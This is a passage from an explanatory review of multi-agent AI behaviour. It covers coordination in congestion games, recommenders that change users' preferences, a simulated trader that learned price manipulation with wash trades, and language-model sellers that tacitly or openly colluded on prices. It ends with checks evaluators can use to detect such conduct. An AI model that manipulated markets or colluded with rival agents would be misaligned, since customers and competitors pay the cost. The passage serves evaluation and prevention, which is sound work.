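An explicit rule is more dependable if it covers every case. Ezaki and colleagues first told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and to choose freely otherwise. Haiku's groups then finished 7.33 jobs instead of 6, but Luna's finished 5.25 instead of 6.25, because more than half of the agents that were free to choose also chose B. With a complete rule, which sent all the others to A, Haiku's and Sol's groups each finished 7.46 jobs, but Luna's did no better than with the partial rule.

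It may be simpler for the software to make the random choice itself. Some ordinary programs already wait a random time before retrying a failed request, so that they don't all retry at once. In Great Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require home and workplace chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes by default before they start, so that cars set to charge when cheap electricity begins don't all switch on together.

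Randomization leaves some waste, because the number of agents choosing each option still varies by chance. The waste matters less in large groups. On the two roads, having N drivers toss coins adds an average of 40/N minutes to the ideal 60, which is 2 minutes for 20 drivers and 0.04 for a thousand.

Warning only some agents can also divide a group. In the two-road game, about 70% of the agents that saw travel times took the emptier road, compared with 4% of those that saw the warning. If a share x gets the warning and the rest get travel times, the roads should balance when

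0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x = 0.5

which gives x = 0.30. The researchers' best result in groups of 50 came close to this, with 12 agents warned and an average trip of 63.5 minutes. The operator has to know how the model responds to each message, though, and an update to the base model could change the right proportion.

Mixing models helped agents differ in the word-choice games run by Ballestero and colleagues, but different models can still follow the same rule. When Sol and two Gemini models were given the same identifiers, they made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, against 53% expected by chance. Nobody has yet tested mixed models on the two roads or the two servers.

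Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that diversity can even be harmful. Seven small language models from three families competed for one to six places. When there was room for fewer than about half of them, diverse agents that also learned from their results overloaded the resource more often than a baseline Johnson labels "identical" models. When there was more room, they almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software.

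That advice doesn't follow from the comparison. In the baseline calculation, each agent independently tosses a coin weighted to match the capacity. Copies of one model may instead make the same choice, as the agents on the two roads did. In another calculation, identical agents that learned from their results did worst when places were scarce. Johnson's findings support independent randomization more than they support using identical models.

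Operators might also try changing how the software describes the situation to agents, but the effect is hard to predict. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. Each agent read where the others were, then moved forward, moved back or stayed. GPT-5.4 mini agents bunched together in all 12 runs when the software summarized the positions in six numbers, and in none when it listed how many agents were in each part of the circle. When each move covered a larger distance, the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 agents were exactly reversed. The agents had no goal and no limited resource to share, so the experiment doesn't show which format would relieve congestion. But a format that spreads out one model's agents could make another model's agents bunch together.

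Central assignment could in principle finish all eight jobs every time. Ezaki and colleagues propose a coordinating AI that sees every waiting job, assigns each in turn and updates the remaining capacity as it goes. They haven't tested it, and they suggest comparing it with a simple scheduling program, which might do just as well. In the office tasks of Paliskara and colleagues, single coordinators usually did better than separate agents. Either the AI or the scheduling program would need current information about capacity. If it used the late status report, it would send every job to B and finish two. With nine jobs and room for eight, it would also have to decide whose job misses the deadline.

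## Checking that awareness has not become manipulation or collusion

An agent that knows how its actions change its environment can use that knowledge to avoid harm or to profit at other people's expense. In the earlier fishing example, an agent that held back caught more over the year and left more for the others. The lone buyer, by contrast, gains 250 when it learns to buy 50 units instead of 100, but its sellers lose 375 if the price line reflects the cost of supplying each unit. In that case, correcting the buyer's mistake leaves the buyer and sellers together 125 worse off.

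### The case for keeping an agent short-sighted

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) argues that some agents should not learn to use their influence. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. The designer wants only better predictions, but the score rewards both. Since nobody can list and penalise every unwanted kind of influence, Krueger and colleagues suggest hiding the incentive by training the system so that it never learns that influencing people raises its score. For example, an algorithm that counts only its immediate reward should have no incentive to change what users will want tomorrow.

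They found that this protection is easily lost. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its current reward by 0.5 but lowered its next reward by 1. A short-sighted agent should therefore defect, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve its own future environment. Ordinary training produced agents that defected, as intended. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, although their reward still covered only the present.

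Q-learning could fail even without population-based training. In three of five runs, an agent set to ignore the future cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Such an agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly records cooperation after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection after defection, with a reward of −0.5. Cooperation therefore appears to bring the higher reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. In 20 pairs of runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Among recommenders that were over 60% accurate, it caused more change even at the same accuracy. The simulation shows that a new training method can increase a recommender's influence, but it doesn't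 measure how far real recommenders change people's preferences, because the researchers built both kinds of change into it.

One remedy is to move each learner between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from any changes the first one caused. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in the simple tests, but didn't work well in the recommender simulation.

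### Why unaware agents can still do harm

Hiding an agent's incentive to change its environment doesn't remove its effect on that environment, and an agent that doesn't model its effect can't limit it. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the effect remains, and their ordinary recommenders changed users too. They also cite a model that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for asthmatic patients because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors relied on the model and treated them less aggressively, patients could die even though the model had no incentive to cause it. Similarly, sellers whose models omit their rivals can end up charging monopoly prices.

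Some agents also need to change their environment. A collision warning is useful because the driver reacts and avoids the predicted crash. Krueger and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to give a recommender the goal of keeping users' preferences fixed, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence.

Short-sightedness therefore makes most sense when the agent's job doesn't require influence and someone else measures and limits its effect. For example, a buyer that ignores its own effect on the price would buy 50 units if that were its limit, without knowing the reason for the limit. Someone who has estimated that effect has to set the limit.

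### Execution agents with memory

Traders with a lot to sell usually spread their sales over time to limit the fall in price. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained two agents that each had to sell 100 units over ten periods. Each sale lowered the price for both agents, and part of each drop was permanent.

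With these settings, if both agents sell 10 units per period, each loses 13.0 compared with selling everything at the starting price. But each agent can gain by selling before the other's sales push the price down. In the competitive benchmark, an approximate Nash equilibrium, each sells about 19 units in the first period and 4 in the last, and loses about 13.7.

Agents that fixed their whole schedule in advance ended up at this benchmark. Agents that saw the current price, the time and their remaining units stayed near it in most runs, even when the researchers changed the network to make more use of the price. When agents could also see earlier prices and their own earlier sales, both did better than the benchmark in many runs. They still didn't sell completely evenly, even when trained for six times as long.

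Past prices help because each fall shows how much the other agent sold. The simulated price had almost no random movement, so an agent could infer those sales almost exactly. In a noisier market, price history would reveal less and the effect might disappear, but the main experiments don't test this.

It is also uncertain whether the agents cooperated. Koulouris and Campajola's reward formula includes an extra penalty for an agent's own large sales. Two selfish agents facing that penalty would sell more evenly and lose about 13.3 each, roughly halfway between the benchmark and even selling. The agents with memory also ended up between those two results. Memory clearly changed their behaviour, since agents without it had the same reward, but it may have helped them compete better under that reward rather than cooperate.

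### A simulated institution that learned to manipulate prices

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated one large institution trading with 20,000 small investors who tended to buy after price rises. An evolutionary search adjusted the institution's small neural network to increase its final return.

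Over 2,000 trading days, the institution repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, then spent 38 days pushing the price up with wash trades, in which it bought and sold at the same time. It sold its holding over the next 130 days, then waited 28 days before buying again. Its average return was 37.7%, while buying and holding lost 33%. The cycles still appeared with a simpler network that had no memory. Removing the effect of wash trades on the price, without retraining, raised the return slightly, so preventing that tactic alone might not stop the manipulation.

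Zhou and colleagues conclude that the cycles require square-root impact. Their evidence is weak, because it comes from a simplified pair of equations and they do not report retraining any agent under linear impact. They also contradict themselves about whether linear impact would make a market of small investors stable or unstable. The same equations predict that the cycles do not last when the institution's capital is below about 1.3% of the value of the tradable shares, but agents trained with 1% still made a profit.

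The simulation applies the square-root rule to each day's order separately, which can make manipulation profitable. Suppose trading n units in one day moves the price by √n, and the change lasts. An agent that buys one unit a day for 16 days pushes the price from 100 to 116 and pays 108.5 on average. If it then sells all 16 units in one day, the price falls by only 4, so it sells at 112 and makes 3.5 per unit. If impact were proportional to order size, the sale would return the price to 100 and the agent would lose money.

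In real markets, the square-root law applies to the whole order, however slowly the trader completes it. Buying 16 units would raise the price by 4 in total, and the agent would have nothing to gain. The institution's strategy was more complicated because it also sold slowly, but its profits may depend on the same feature of the simulation.

### Price-fixing by language-model sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set the prices of competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It could leave notes for itself but couldn't message its rival. Its prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. With a unit cost of 1, the Nash price was 1.47 and the joint monopoly price was 1.92.

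The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. Agents reminded that lower prices usually increase sales volume charged an average of 1.69 by the end. Agents reminded to protect profit charged more and earned close to monopoly profits. When the researchers repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, so two years of progress in models had not removed the effect.

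To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with new ones. Plans to avoid a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and plans to undercut lowered it by 0.038. Both changes are small compared with the monopoly margin of 0.92. The results are good evidence that plans to avoid a price war helped keep prices high, but these plans may not be the main cause.

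The prices agents charge depend heavily on what they can see. In five runs per setting, *How language model agents reshape price competition* found that similar agents charged close to the monopoly price when they saw a full record of both sellers' prices. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the record with a summary roughly halved the excess over the Nash price. With both changes, and with agents choosing a range of prices to use for 50 periods at a time, only 13% of the excess remained.

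Hiding prices doesn't protect customers in every market, though. In one run from the same study, only one of two competing agents could see the other's price. That agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with competitive prices below 0.13 and a maximum of 0.36.

Having more sellers doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with ten runs for each number of sellers. High prices took hold after an average of 195 rounds with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. With five, they never took hold within 1,000 rounds. But in a single run reported in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, four sellers settled at the maximum price after only 74 periods.

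Prompt wording can have a large effect, but not always the one a designer expects. Fish and colleagues told sellers to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a price war less of a threat, but prices didn't change. In a separate auction, two bidders competed for an item they valued equally. Bidders reminded that low bids cost less kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% for those reminded that high bids win more often.

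Agents that can send messages may agree on prices openly. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message each other. OpenAI's o3 model rated each game for illegal coordination. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These figures depend on o3's judgement, and the prompt may have made agents less careful by telling them that another system handled risk checks. The study didn't test whether a clear ban on coordination would stop it. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business.

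Agents can collude without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that could sell several goods divided the markets between them. An evaluator should therefore also record which goods each agent sells.

### Checks an evaluator can run

Asking the agent about its intentions is not enough. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. Searching an agent's notes can also miss the problem, since only 221 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 sellers' plans expressed a wish to avoid a price war.

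To see who gains and who loses from the agent's awareness, the evaluator runs the market once with the agent and once with a version that ignores its own effect, then compares the results for the agent's owner, its competitors and its customers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* made a similar comparison between kinds of sellers. Customers kept 95% of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the summarised, hidden-price design, and 15% when both saw the full record. A large share of profit for one seller is not a warning sign by itself. An agent of the summarised type earned over 70% of the sellers' profits against standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them.

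**An evaluator can test the agent with naive partners.** Garcia Segura and colleagues compared a shaping agent paired with a naive partner to a pair of naive learners. The shaping agent exploited its partner in the prisoner's dilemma but led both to a better outcome in the stag hunt, so the evaluator has to test the agent in the kind of situation it will work in.

To check the execution agents for collusion, the evaluator could replace one of them with a partner that can't react. This would mean replaying that agent's average sales as a fixed schedule and training a new agent with memory against it. If the new agent sold faster than the original agents did, their restraint probably depended on how the partner would react. If it sold at the same pace, they were probably just competing. Koulouris and Campajola ran a test like this only on agents that committed to a schedule in advance, so it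 remains a proposal for agents with memory.

To test for collusion, the evaluator makes one seller cut its price for a single period and checks whether the other cuts its own price further or for longer than its best response requires. Fish and colleagues found that sellers tended to follow their rivals' price changes. This fits a pattern of reward and punishment, but competing sellers also lower their prices when a rival does. *How language model agents reshape price competition* proposes a fuller test but does not carry it out. That test would search for any policy that would earn the agent more while its rivals keep responding.

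**The evaluator should look for trades that profit only because they move the price.** The evaluator calculates the profit from the agent's orders in the reactive market, then again at the prices that would have occurred without them. An agent's impact on prices normally reduces its profit, so the evaluator should investigate if the impact increases profit. In the 16-unit example, the agent makes 56 with its impact and nothing without it. Profit should count only the cash left after the agent has sold its holding, not paper gains on shares it still owns. Noble and colleagues switched off a strategy's own effect to measure how much that effect cost, but using the comparison to detect manipulation is a proposal.

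**Evaluators can measure accuracy separately from influence.** Krueger and colleagues tried a version of this by comparing how much recommenders changed their users at the same level of accuracy. A more direct test, still a proposal, is to withhold a random sample of forecasts and score them against what happens when nobody sees them. In the earlier forecasting example, a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.20 when published, the lowest of any published forecast, but 0.70 when withheld. An evaluator could test a recommender by scoring its predictions on similar users whom another system has been serving. If the recommender's advantage in accuracy disappears with those users, that advantage probably came from changing its own users.

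An agent that passes these checks in one market may fail in another. *How language model agents reshape price competition* therefore recommends varying the rivals, the form of the price history and how often the agent acts. It also suggests recording the model version, prompt, memory and everything the agent saw. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes adapting measures already used against human cartels.
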